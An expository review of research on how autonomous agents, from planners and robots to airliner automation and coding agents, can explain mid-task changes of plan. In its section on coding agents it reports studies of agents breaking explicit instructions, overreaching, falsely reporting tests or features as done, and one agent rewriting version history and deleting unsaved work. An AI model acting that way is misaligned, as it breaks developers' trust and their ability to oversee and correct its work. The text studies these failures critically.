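# How agents can explain a change of plan or policy during a task

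## Plans, policies and what an explanation of a change must say

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a delivery robot, a self-driving car or a software assistant that repairs code. Agents often change course partway through a task because a road has closed, a search has found nothing or someone has changed the instructions. The people around them may have been counting on the old course, and usually see only that the agent has left it. Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, mention a passenger whose car takes an unfamiliar turn and a commander whose robot has abandoned a high-priority goal for another, both of whom would want a reason. Research on how agents can explain such changes comes mostly from automated planning, the branch of AI concerned with choosing actions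 ahead of time, with help from robotics, psychology, philosophy and research on language models.

Suppose a hospital robot must carry a sample to the laboratory. From where it stands, the corridor normally takes 4 minutes, the tunnel 6, the lift 7 and the outdoor path 9. The robot plans to take the corridor, finds it locked and switches to the lift. Unlike the person watching it, the robot knows that the tunnel is closed and that ice has raised the time for the outdoor path to 12 minutes.

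### Plans and policies

A plan is a set of actions chosen in advance to reach a goal, either in a strict sequence or in a partial order that leaves some of the timing open. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) gives the standard formal definition of a sequential plan. A planning problem consists of facts that can be true or false, a starting state, a goal, and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions (facts that must hold before the agent can perform it), effects (facts it makes true or false) and a cost. A plan is valid if performing its actions in order leads from the starting state to one where the goal holds. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, and a valid plan is optimal if no other valid plan costs less.

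A plan can stop being valid, or it can remain valid but stop being optimal because a better plan becomes available. Whether a plan is valid or optimal also depends on whose model of the world one uses. The person's model, meaning what the person believes about the agent's situation, abilities and goals, may differ from the agent's own, so a plan that is optimal for the agent can look foolish to the person.

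A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state the agent may meet. Wertheim and Brafman (2025), in *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics*, explain that a fixed plan assumes a predictable world, which robots rarely have. A policy allows for different observations, but computing a complete one in advance is often infeasible. Many systems therefore use a plan and make a new one whenever they observe something unexpected. Others look ahead at each step and commit only to the next action.

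These designs can be impossible to tell apart from the outside. In every case, the hospital robot turns from the locked door to the lift. If it was following a plan, it has abandoned that plan. If it was following a policy that covers locked corridors, it is still following the same policy in a different state. If it picks one action at a time, it never had a plan to abandon, although the person watching had reasonably inferred one. The question "Why did you change your plan?" has a false premise in the last two cases, and a good answer has to correct it.

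### Monitoring, triggers and re-planning

A change of plan is not in itself a sign that an agent is malfunctioning. In their textbook *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2024) treat re-planning as a normal part of acting in an open world. They expect plans to fail where outside events are hard to predict, and they advise designers to build in re-planning from the start.

Execution monitoring makes re-planning possible by checking during a task whether what the plan relies on still holds. Wertheim and Brafman distinguish it from plain sensing by the intention to respond. For example, a robot that keeps its position up to date is sensing, while one that checks whether an action has got stuck, so that it can halt and plan again, is monitoring. According to Ghallab and colleagues, monitoring includes detecting discrepancies between prediction and observation, diagnosing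 their causes and taking the first steps to recover. Diagnosis matters most for explanation, because a robot that detects only that a door failed to open cannot tell a nurse whether the door is locked or its own arm is broken, and the nurse would respond very differently to the two.

The trigger is the new information that led the agent to give up or revise its plan. Many surprises have no bearing on the plan, so they are not triggers. The information may reach the agent long after the fact it concerns. For example, the corridor might have been locked since morning, but the trigger is the robot's discovery that it is locked.

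Re-planning is making a new plan during execution, either from scratch or by repairing the old one. Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati (2014), in *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning*, define it as a problem of its own. The agent has solved a problem ⟨I, G⟩, with initial state I and goals G. The world then changes, and the problem becomes ⟨I′, G′⟩, where the goals may or may not have changed. The new plan must solve the new problem and satisfy a set of constraints that come from the old plan. If the agent plans from scratch, there are no such constraints. Otherwise, they may favour plans that resemble the old one, or penalise the agent for breaking commitments that others rely on. One reason the paper gives for preferring similar plans is that someone may have to explain the changes to human supervisors. On this view, the effort of explaining changes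 can affect which new plan the agent picks.

The term has a broader meaning for language-model agents, which are language models that work on a task in steps, using tools and reading their results. *Plan-and-Act* (2025) describes a system in which a planner updates the plan after every step. One original plan included the instruction to identify a project's top contributor and follow them. Once the agent had opened the list of contributors, the planner added what the agent had found to the remaining steps. This changed the text of the plan but not the course of action a person would expect. Because such an agent revises its plan so often, announcing every revision would make it hard to notice the few that people need to know about.

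### Four kinds of change

The most familiar reason to change a plan is that it can no longer work, as with the locked corridor. Borrajo and Veloso (2024) observe in *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis* that most monitoring looks only for this. They study a different case, where the old plan still works but a better option has appeared. In their example, a robot must pick up two objects in two rooms, which takes six actions: go to the first room, prepare and grasp the object there, then do the same in the second. After the first move, another agent hands it the second object. Two of the remaining five actions are now enough, and the robot never visits the second room. Someone waiting there would see that the robot didn't arrive, even though nothing had gone wrong.

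Opportunities can shorten a plan considerably. In Borrajo and Veloso's largest simulated version of this task, the initial plan had 119 actions, but the robot performed only about 70 when opportunities arose with a probability of 0.5 per step. The experimenters chose that probability, so the result shows how much a plan can shrink but not how often this happens in a real building.

In other cases the goal has changed. A person may have issued a new instruction, or the agent may have revised its own goals, which planning researchers call goal reasoning. Ghallab and colleagues cite the DS1 spacecraft, whose Mission Manager reviewed the mission's progress and selected the goals for the next planning period. Facts about obstacles and travel times explain little in these cases, because the old plan may still have worked for the old goal. The agent has to explain who or what changed the goal, and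 why.

Finally, the policy itself may have been updated or switched, which can happen without any event in the world. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, study agents that change after a user corrects them. The system holds six pre-trained policies and, after each round of corrections, proposes the nearby one that agrees best with what the user has said so far. The user must judge whether V(new) > V(old), where V is a policy's expected total reward, scored by the user's preferences and with later rewards discounted. This is hard to judge from one episode, because a policy covers every state and the two may differ only in states the user has not watched. Solomon and colleagues also point out that people tend to assume an update is an improvement, when it may do nothing or make matters worse.

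The boundaries between these kinds of change are not always sharp. A closed road can make a plan harder without making it impossible, and if an agent then drops its goal because it is no longer worth the effort, an obstacle has led to a change of goal. The distinction is still worth keeping, because an explanation suited to one kind of change can mislead about another. If an operator sends a robot elsewhere and the robot reports that "the corridor was unavailable", it has given the wrong kind of reason, even if the corridor was locked.

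### Why this rather than that, and why now

A request for an explanation nearly always implies a comparison. A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this rather than that?", and for a change of plan the comparison is usually between the new plan and the old one. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, draws on a long philosophical literature to argue that people ask such questions when something surprises them, and that the "that" reveals what they had expected. He calls the event that occurred the fact and the imagined alternative the foil. He builds on the philosopher Peter Lipton's Difference Condition, under which an explanation of why P rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q's not happening. The explainer can leave out everything the two cases share, such as the robot's charged battery when someone asks why it took the lift rather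 than the corridor.

Miller also distinguishes two questions that are easy to confuse. "Why P rather than Q?" compares what happened with something that did not happen, while "Why P now, but Q earlier?" compares it with something that happened before. People may ask both about a change during a task. Suppose again that the corridor had been locked since morning. The lock explains why the robot is taking the lift rather than the corridor. It does not explain why the robot was heading for the corridor a minute ago and is heading for the lift now, since the corridor was locked at both times. The robot changed its route because it found out about the lock. A person who accepts that the robot cannot use the corridor may also want to know why it did not choose another route, such as the tunnel, and the lock does not explain that.

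*Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017), which helped set the field's agenda, lists six questions that a planning system should be able to answer. Two are about re-planning, and each of those can be read in two ways.

One question is "Why do I need to replan at this point?" The questioner may not know what has gone differently than expected, or may know but not see why it matters. In the second case, the answer must name something the plan depended on that has turned out to be false. In their example, an underwater inspection vehicle is observing an inspection point at time 215 in its plan when it discovers that two waypoints are not connected. The plan does not call for travel between them until time 401. An operator could know about the missing connection and still see no cause for alarm, because everything the vehicle is doing at that moment is going well.

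The other question, "Why do I not need to replan at this point?", arises when something looks wrong to an observer but the agent carries on. The observer may have noticed a real departure from the plan, such as a current that slows the vehicle, and want to know why the plan still works. Or everything may be going to plan, but the observer expected something else. Fox and colleagues describe, for a different purpose, a planner for an electricity network that reverses the current through a transformer early in the afternoon because the network will have no room left for the switch by the evening peak. An operator who did not know this might well mistake the scheduled reversal for a fault.

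That last reading poses a problem for any agent that explains itself only when its monitoring detects a mismatch between the world and its predictions. Here the world matches the agent's predictions, but the plan doesn't match the person's model, so the monitoring detects nothing. The agent can foresee the question only if it keeps some estimate of what the person expects.

These two questions do not cover everything a person may ask about a change. Fox and colleagues tie the need to re-plan to plan failure, which leaves out changes prompted by better options or new goals. Neither question covers why the agent chose this particular replacement. For that, one has to use other questions from their list, about why the planner did not do something else and by what measure its choice is better.

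### What a full answer contains

Together, these questions suggest a four-part answer: what the agent learned, why it matters to the old plan, why the agent chose the new plan, and what changes for the person.

Existing accounts each cover part of this. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review of explanation in robotics, lists a separate type of explanation in which the robot reports that it has unexpectedly reached a wrong state and stopped its plan. The person must still work out what happens next. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), a framework for grading language-model agents, covers more. Under its rubric, the grader must identify the trigger, explain why the original plan was insufficient, decide whether the reason for re-planning was justified, and then judge the new plan as a correction to that specific problem. Langley and colleagues want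 the agent to report how events diverged from the plan, how it adapted and why, and which alternatives it considered when it drew up a plan.

The person's model matters most when the agent explains why it chose the new plan. The robotics review stresses that an explanation based on the robot's internal model is of little use to someone who does not share that model. One remedy is model reconciliation, which *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes as passing on the fewest updates that bring the person's model into line with the agent's. In the hospital, the candidate updates are that the tunnel is closed and that the path is icy.

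The effect on the person gets the least attention in these accounts. Talamadupula and colleagues come closest when they point out that others may have built their own plans on the old one. A technician waiting for the sample may care much less about locks and lifts than about when it will arrive, or whether someone should go and open the corridor.

How much of the explanation each part needs depends on the kind of change. When a new opportunity prompts the change, the agent has no fault in the old plan to report and only needs to say that it is no longer the best. When a policy is updated, most of the explanation covers the consequences for the person, because the update also affects situations that have not come up yet.

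An answer can contain all four parts and still be untrue. A faithful explanation names what caused the change, not just a plausible reason for it. Sreedharan and colleagues also distinguish sound explanations from satisfying ones, and suggest testing whether the decision would change if the stated reason were removed. For example, if a robot says it changed route because the corridor was blocked, it should have kept to the corridor had it been open. They warn that a system trained to give explanations people like may learn to tell them what they want to hear.

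The evidence on these questions is of several kinds, and none can replace the others. Observation of systems in use shows what happens to pilots and programmers under real pressure, but seldom isolates the explanation as the cause. Surveys record what people say they want, which may not be what helps them. Controlled experiments can show that an explanation made a difference, usually in a small artificial task such as the grid of coloured balls and lava that Solomon and colleagues used. Philosophical and logical analysis can establish when a change is justified, but not how often agents meet that standard. Formal planning methods can guarantee that an explanation is correct if the model behind it is correct too. Computational studies of learned policies can locate where behaviour changed without showing whether anyone understands the result. Tests of language-model agents can provide evidence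 about whether a stated reason was the real one. Even a single experiment can include measures that disagree. Langley and colleagues propose judging explanations both by people's ratings and trust and by how well people can afterwards predict the agent. A fluent but false explanation could raise the ratings while making the predictions worse. Pooling such results would hide these disagreements, so it is better to consider each kind of evidence separately.

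## Observation of systems in use: cockpits and coding agents

Aviation researchers were the first to look closely at unannounced changes by automated systems. By the late 1980s, pilots could enter a whole route into an airliner's computer and supervise while it flew the aircraft. Earl Wiener summed up his studies of these cockpits with the three questions he heard most: what the automation was doing, why it had done that and what it would do next. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) looked for the causes of this confusion through a survey, observation of pilots in training and a simulator study.

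### Mode changes in the cockpit

They studied the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300, which controls the aircraft through modes. A mode is a set of rules for controlling something such as height or speed. In one mode, for example, the aircraft climbs at a set rate, while in another it keeps a set airspeed and lets the rate of climb vary. The mode may change because a pilot presses a button, the aircraft reaches a target altitude, or the system is keeping the aircraft out of an unsafe state. If a pilot asks for such a steep climb that the aircraft loses too much speed, the system abandons the requested rate and switches to the mode that protects the airspeed. The rate of climb can then change sharply even though nobody has touched the controls.

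From an engineer's point of view, the system is still following the same policy, because its designers specified the switch in advance. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) reports that designers often responded to evidence of trouble by pointing out that the system had "performed as designed", which may well have been true but did not help a pilot who had expected something else.

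Psychologists already used the term mode error for doing something that would be right in one mode while the device is in another. Sarter and Woods thought this idea too narrow for automation that changes mode by itself, because a pilot can then make a mistake by doing nothing. They proposed the term mode awareness for the ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next, and mode confusion is the loss of that ability.

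One example is the 1990 crash of an airliner at Bangalore. One of the pilots selected a lower altitude, which normally just gives the automation a new target. But the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target, so the selection also switched it to a mode that puts the engines at idle and ignores any altitude limits already entered. The crew found out about the mode change 10 seconds before impact.

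An automation surprise occurs when the automation does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. According to Woods and Sarter, surprises are most likely when three things coincide: the automation acts without an immediate instruction, the pilots have gaps in their understanding of how it works, and the displays give little feedback about what it is doing and will do next. They also found that crews seldom discover the misunderstanding from the displays, and usually notice it only when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then they may have little time to recover.

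The displays do announce mode changes with a short label at the top of each pilot's main screen, which has a box around it for the first few seconds. *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (Dekker, 2009) cites 2001 eye-tracking research by Mumaw and colleagues, in which pilots did not look at the label during 45% of the automatic changes they expected and 62% of those they did not expect. They were therefore most likely to miss the label when they most needed it, which makes sense if people look at a display when they expect it to change.

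### What the pilot studies counted

Sarter and Woods sent their questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline and asked them to describe times when the system had surprised them. The 135 replies included 28 reports of mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. Only two groups were larger, one about the automatic control of climbs and descents and the other about data entry. The replies show what kinds of surprise occur but not how often, because nobody counted the flights without surprises.

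Some of the reports concern a change that the pilots expected but that did not happen. In one, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The crew did so but did not update the cruising altitude stored in the computer. When the aircraft reached the point where the display showed it would begin its descent, it flew straight on. The automation was still following its plan, which the pilots had misunderstood. By the time they worked out why the aircraft had not descended, its speed had fallen from 280 knots to 190.

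Sarter and Woods then watched ten crews learning to fly the aircraft across 15 training sessions. One of the most common problems was keeping track of mode changes the crew had not commanded. For example, after the aircraft levelled off and switched to holding its altitude, the crew had to remember to engage a climbing mode again before the aircraft would go any higher.

Twenty airline pilots took part in the simulator study, 14 of them with experience on the 737-300. Each flew a simulated one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with events chosen to test their understanding of the automation. Before take-off, the experimenters asked the pilots how they would abandon the take-off at 40 knots. At that speed, a pilot who pulls the thrust levers back must also disconnect the autothrottle, the system that moves the levers automatically, or it will push them forward again. Sixteen of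 the 20 left this step out. Only five could name both of the main labels that should appear on the display during the take-off run.

Later in the flight, the experimenters cut off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, and the indications that depended on it vanished from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking straight at the display.

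These failures were more common than earlier surveys had suggested. Sarter and Woods think this is because pilots can handle years of ordinary flying with a few familiar modes, so they rarely discover the gaps in their knowledge. One told the experimenters, "I never knew that I did not know this." A pilot who is unaware of a gap will not ask for an explanation or report the lack of one in a survey. The study was small and used a training simulator, and its designers chose rare and difficult situations, so the failure rates do not apply to routine flights.

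### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed about 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, killing nine people. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) traces the accident to a fault in a radio altimeter, an instrument that measures height above the ground. The left of the aircraft's two radio altimeters gave a height of −8 feet during the approach, and the system did not detect the error. The autopilot, which was steering the aircraft, used the working right altimeter, but the autothrottle, which controlled the engines and therefore the speed, used the faulty left one.

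The autothrottle has a mode called "retard flare", which cuts the engines to idle just before touchdown. It comes on when four conditions hold:

- The radio height is below 27 feet.
- The flaps are out by more than 12.5 degrees.
- The autothrottle is in a mode that controls speed.
- The aircraft is neither holding a selected altitude nor moving to one.

Air traffic control had brought the aircraft in at 2,000 feet, above the normal path down to the runway. To get down to that path, the crew selected a mode that makes the aircraft descend at a fixed rate. This ended the altitude hold, which met the last condition. The autothrottle cut the engines to idle, and the word RETARD appeared on both pilots' displays.

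Dekker, who analysed the crew's actions for the Dutch investigation, explains why this caused no alarm. The aircraft has a second mode, used in ordinary descents, with the same label. The crew needed idle engines to lose both height and speed, and for the first 70 of the 100 seconds during which the aircraft slowed down, it did exactly what they wanted. In the ordinary mode, the autothrottle would then have resumed control of the speed and kept it at the 144 knots they had selected for landing. In retard flare, it let the speed keep falling. To realise this, the crew had to notice that the aircraft had not stopped slowing down and that the label had not changed, while they were busy with the landing checklist.

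The control columns began to shake at about 460 feet, a warning that the wings were close to losing lift. The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward, but the captain then took over the controls, and the Board assumes this interrupted the first officer. The autothrottle, still in the same mode, pulled the levers back to idle. The crew pushed them fully forward nine seconds after the warning began. By then the aircraft had stalled and, at about 350 feet, was too low to recover.

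The crew knew about the trigger but not why it mattered. The captain's display showed a height of −8 feet, and within seconds of the engines going to idle, a third pilot in the cockpit remarked that they had a radio altimeter failure and the captain agreed. According to Dekker, neither Boeing's pilot manuals nor its training materials revealed that the autothrottle always took its height from the left altimeter, and pilots could reasonably conclude from them that using the right autopilot had isolated the fault. Fox and colleagues anticipated this situation when they distinguished between people who do not know what has gone wrong and people who know but cannot see how it affects the plan. The display also did not show the practical consequence, that the pilots now had to control the speed themselves.

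An agent's explanation can also be useful because it exposes the agent's mistake, not only because it corrects the person's model. In this case the pilots knew roughly how high they were, but the autothrottle was using the wrong height. A message that it had cut the engines for touchdown because the height was −8 feet would have been a faithful explanation. Anyone looking out of the window or at the other altimeter would have seen that it was absurd, and the crew might then have disconnected the autothrottle.

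It is uncertain whether a better message would have saved this flight. The crew did not react when the frame of the airspeed indicator changed colour and began to flash at 126 knots, so they might have missed a better message too. The Dutch Safety Board emphasises their failure to monitor the speed and to recover correctly, and points out that they should have abandoned the approach when their preparations were still unfinished at 1,000 feet. Dekker finds no persuasive evidence that the approach was rushed, and criticises advice to pilots to watch the machine more closely, since people are poor at monitoring systems that nearly always work. The two accounts disagree about what one can reasonably expect of a pilot in that situation.

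Pilots can also cause this kind of change without realising it. In the 2013 crash of Asiana flight 214 at San Francisco, the NTSB, the US accident investigator, found that a pilot trying to descend faster had selected a mode that started a climb instead. The pilot then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle, which put the autothrottle into a mode that does not control airspeed. A useful explanation would have had to tell the pilot that pulling back the levers had left the crew to control the airspeed.

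### What developers object to in coding agents

Coding agents are language-model agents that edit files and run commands in a software project. The developer who uses one is also a supervisor, but the two communicate in text, so researchers can study thousands of cases. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 projects. Some sessions were in a code editor and others at the command line, where developers tend to hand over larger tasks.

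They looked for misalignment, which they define as a breakdown that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or objects. A language model read each session as a whole, with the developer's messages in full but the agent's long turns cut to their beginning and end. It extracted possible episodes, with quotations as evidence. A second pass removed those the quotations did not support, which reduced the number from 29,896 to 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine. The model also sorted the episodes by form, cause and damage. It matched the experts 84% of the time on form, but only 64% on how serious the damage was.

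The sorting produced seven forms of misalignment. An episode can have more than one, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Form | What the agent does | All episodes | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | Breaks an explicit instruction | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread intent | Acts on a wrong interpretation of the request | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Inaccurate self-report | Misreports the state of its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
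| Faulty implementation | Writes incorrect code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Wrong diagnosis | Misjudges the code or the state of the system | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Overreach | Goes beyond what the developer asked for | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Execution error | Issues faulty commands | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

Tang and colleagues had no category for unannounced changes of plan and did not count them. Overreach is probably the closest category. In a typical case, the developer asks a question about the code and the agent starts editing it, or the developer requests a small change and the agent also adds new infrastructure. Some constraint violations look much the same to the developer. One agent was told to make a minimal change so that a single database column could hold empty values, and it turned the job into a full migration.

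In some of these cases, the agent may not have changed its plan at all. In 39% of the episodes of overreach, it had also misread what the developer wanted, so it may have been following a single plan from the beginning that differed from the one the developer had in mind. It would then be more useful for the agent to explain how it understood the request, since any reason it gave for leaving the agreed plan would be false.

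In episodes of inaccurate self-reporting, agents said that they had finished a feature, or that a test or an upload had succeeded, and the developer found straight away that this was untrue. In 28% of these episodes the agent had also broken an instruction, for example by reporting that it had met a condition when the required file was missing. If an agent skips part of a plan without comment, the developer may still notice the gap, but a report that the whole plan is complete gives the developer a reason to stop looking.

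In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost trust in the agent and spent time checking, repeating or redirecting work, but the system was not damaged. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to undo, and most of these involved an agent acting without authorisation. One agent rewrote a project's version history and deleted work that the developer had not yet saved to it.

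Only 9.3% of episodes had a resolution visible in the logs. In 91.5% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself in 3.0%. Tang and colleagues counted an episode only if the developer had objected or made a correction, so the data leave out mistakes that an agent repaired before anyone complained, and the 3.0% does not measure how often agents catch their own mistakes. The results do show that developers were doing a lot of the checking, which becomes harder as they delegate longer tasks. When an episode at the command line caused damage, the damage was more likely to extend beyond the code to things like deployments and external services.

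Between February 2025 and April 2026, misalignment became less frequent per developer message, but constraint violations and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of what remained. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code more than obedience to instructions or honest reporting, because working code is easier to measure. The evidence for this trend is stronger for constraint violations, which showed a statistically significant increase in both settings. The rise in inaccurate self-reports was not significant in either setting alone, so part of it may reflect the growing number of command-line sessions, where such reports are more common. The data end in April 2026, so they don't cover models released since.

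Another analysis from 2026 used a language model to compare what agents told their users in 8,600 coding sessions with the evidence in the trace, such as test results and error messages, so it did not depend on developers' objections. It found severe overstatements of success, meaning ones that were blatant or had serious consequences, in about 2% of sessions. This is compatible with the 22.6% found by Tang and colleagues, which is a share of episodes in which something had already gone wrong and includes minor cases. The two analyses share some data.

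### Task lists and compulsory announcements

If a coding agent keeps a to-do list that the developer can see, it can announce a change of plan there, but this works only if the agent maintains the list honestly. Tang and colleagues found agents that ignored requests to reuse an existing list, or to mark tasks as done only after the developer approved them, even when the developer repeated the request.

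Even an accurate list would have the weakness that Dekker finds in cockpit labels, which show the state of a system but not how it got there or what it will do next. If an agent replaces the item "fix the code that fails the test" with "rewrite the test", the developer can see the new step, but not whether the agent had a good reason for the change, such as finding an error in the test, or had merely failed to fix the code.

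A product could require the agent to give a reason whenever it changes an item. That would help with this example if the reason was true, which one can check only by testing whether agents' stated plans and reasons match what they do. The developer would also have to read the reason, and experience in aviation suggests that this may not happen reliably. Airlines have procedures for pilots to check each mode change on the display and call it out to each other. Dekker cites a study of 12 flights in which crews followed the official procedure for 29 of 512 mode changes. In another study, which covered 19 flights, crews left out about 15% of the callouts overall, but 53% when their workload was high. People drop routine announcements when they are busy, which is a further reason for a coding agent not to announce every small revision.

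### Confusion that leaves no record

Accident reports and session logs both begin with trouble that someone noticed. The 16,118 episodes exclude cases where a developer quietly undid an agent's edit or never discovered that the agent had skipped a step. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps are uneven, because developers are more likely to complain about overreach than about a small bug they can fix in seconds. Their sessions also come only from people who chose to make their logs public. Unexplained changes that turned out well are missing, so these data cannot show what proportion of unexplained changes cause difficulty.

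It is even harder to tell how much of the trouble comes from a missing explanation. The crew of flight 1951 had an ambiguous label, but they also had incomplete manuals, a faulty altimeter, an awkward approach and very little time. A developer who objects when an agent rewrites half a project might object just as strongly if the agent had announced it first, because the problem is the rewriting. Separating the effect of a missing explanation from these other causes would require showing people the same change with and without an explanation, and neither airlines nor software projects make that comparison in their ordinary work.

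## Surveys: which changes people want explained and what they want to hear

Surveys can reach people who were confused but never complained, because researchers show everyone the same behaviour and ask each person whether it needs explaining. Most surveys on this subject are about robots. Few show a robot changing plans. More often, the robot does something viewers did not expect, which can look to them like a change of plan.

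### When people want an explanation

*When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues, 2024) covers the widest range of situations. The researchers showed 186 people 16 videos and asked whether and how the robot should communicate afterwards. An explanation of why the robot had acted as it did was among the two highest-rated responses in every situation except when the robot had behaved normally and succeeded. Apologies and requests for help suited far fewer situations. The researchers' *HRI Video Survey on Preferred Robot Responses* lists scenes with a suboptimal path and a path affected by unforeseen circumstances, so people also want reasons when the robot has not failed outright.

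In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) measured the role of surprise. Their 33 participants, all students or staff at academic institutions, saw a picture of a kitchen with a household robot and read about up to six scenes. In the paper's main example, someone asks the robot to put the dirty cups from the table in the dishwasher. The robot goes to the dishwasher first and opens it, although the table is nearer.

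For each scene, participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one (the probability of a yes divided by the probability of a no) by 3.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.93 to 5.62. If half of the people at one level of surprise wanted an explanation, the model would predict about 77% at the next level and 92% at the one after.

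The 33 participants gave 120 answers, which the analysis appears to treat as independent, so the interval is probably too narrow. There is little doubt about the direction of the effect, though. Wang and colleagues also chose only scenes where the robot's action was likely to seem odd, so their data provide little evidence about routine behaviour.

*The Need for Verbal Robot Explanations* (Han, Phillips and Yanco, 2021) reports a much larger survey, in which 366 people watched a video of a robot failing to hand over a cup as it had been told to. The cup was slightly out of reach, but the viewers did not know this. The robot either did nothing, turned its head to the cup, or turned its head and repeatedly moved its arm towards the cup. In half of the versions it also shook its head. Participants agreed in all six conditions that the robot should explain itself. They wanted it to do so on the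 spot and much as a person would, with a short summary and answers to only a few follow-up questions. The main conclusions held when the researchers repeated the study 15 months later with another 366 people.

The gestures were meant to show that the robot could not reach the cup, but they often added to the confusion. A companion analysis, *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (Han and Yanco, 2020), reports that viewers took the headshake for disobedience and could not tell what the arm movement was for. An agent that changes its plan can't rely on its behaviour to make the reason obvious.

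Han and Yanco also sorted participants' reasons for wanting an explanation. The most common reason, given by 26.3%, was that the robot had not done what they expected. Another 22% wanted to confirm that the robot could do the task, would do it, or would do it correctly. A further 11.6% wanted to fix the robot or get it fixed, and 5.6% wanted to correct what they had done themselves. The last two groups needed to know what they could do next, a part of an explanation that existing accounts tend to neglect.

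Ngo, Carter and Steinfeld (2024), in *Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation During a Pick-and-Place Task*, repeated part of the study in person with 24 people and a different robot. Of these participants, 79% wanted an explanation whenever something unexpected happened, while 17% preferred to wait until the end. Also, 79% thought the robot should get their attention first, and three-quarters suggested a louder voice or some other sound. Silent labels on cockpit displays don't get pilots' attention first, and pilots often miss them.

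### What people want to hear

Wang and colleagues also asked participants to rate six explanations of each action for usefulness, from 1 to 5.

| Content of the explanation | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Key circumstances behind the action | 4.38 |
| Key circumstances and a redundant later action | 4.06 |
| Extensive account of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Extensive account of its current intentions | 3.34 |
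| High-level goal only | 1.59 |
| Action only | 1.53 |

In the dishwasher example, the key circumstance is that the door is closed. Participants rated explanations that gave this kind of circumstance well above those that stated only the goal or the action, and somewhat above longer ones that mixed it with other facts.

The two lowest scores need careful interpretation. Participants had already read what the task was and what the robot had done, so an explanation that repeated either could not add anything. Someone who walks into the kitchen halfway through may not know these things. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025), which presents a dataset of users' questions for robots, reports that novices are more likely than experienced users to ask for simple facts, such as what the robot did. And when an agent changes course because someone has given it a new goal, stating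 that goal gives people new information.

It is less clear how short an explanation should be. On average, participants in Ngo and colleagues' experiment agreed that the robot should explain itself concisely, but also leaned slightly towards wanting a very detailed explanation. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, compared short and full explanations using 104 responses to scenes with a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. The full version listed the goals, beliefs and preferences behind an action. The short version kept only those that distinguished the action from one particular alternative. People preferred the short version in two scenes and the full version in two others, and showed no significant preference in the remaining two.

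When the robot mixed the batter by hand, for example, people preferred the short explanation that it had no mixer. They preferred the full explanation in one of the drone scenes, where a drone had agreed to guide a rescuer but flew towards a charging station because its battery was low. The full explanation mentioned the low battery. The short one was that the drone was not yet at the station, which explains why it was flying there instead of charging, but most people would surely have wondered why it was not guiding the rescuer.

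Winikoff suggests that a similar mismatch explains the other preference for a full explanation, and recommends letting users specify the alternative they have in mind. A short answer works only if it addresses that alternative. When an agent changes its plan, the old plan is a good first guess at the alternative, provided the person knew about it.

### Two algorithms for household robots

Wang and colleagues turned their findings into two algorithms, one for deciding when to explain and one for deciding what to include. Both are for robots with a belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture, which stores the robot's beliefs about the world, its goals, and the plans it has committed to, called intentions. An intention can be part of a larger one, as opening the dishwasher is part of putting away a cup.

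The first algorithm keeps a set N(a) for each action a, containing the actions that the person expects after it. When the robot adopts a plan, the algorithm checks each pair of consecutive actions. If the second action is not in the first action's set, the algorithm marks it for explanation and adds it to the set, so it counts as expected next time. If the sets start empty, the robot explains every transition once. A designer can avoid this by filling in obvious pairs beforehand, such as opening a door and going through it. The robot can also keep separate sets for different people, since someone who did not hear the order to clean the kitchen may not know why the robot is going there.

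The second algorithm gathers the conditions that led the robot to adopt its current intention and the larger intentions above it. It then searches forward through the plan for the first action that will change one of those conditions, and returns the conditions and the actions up to that point. For the trip to the dishwasher, it finds that the door is closed and that a later action will open it. The robot can then explain that the dishwasher is closed and that it is going there to open it.

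The first algorithm tracks what the person expects, so it can prompt an explanation even when everything is going to plan. But it detects changes of plan poorly, because the published procedure compares only actions within a single plan. It does not check the step from the last action of an abandoned plan to the first action of its replacement. A designer could fix this by adding the last action performed before the change to the comparison.

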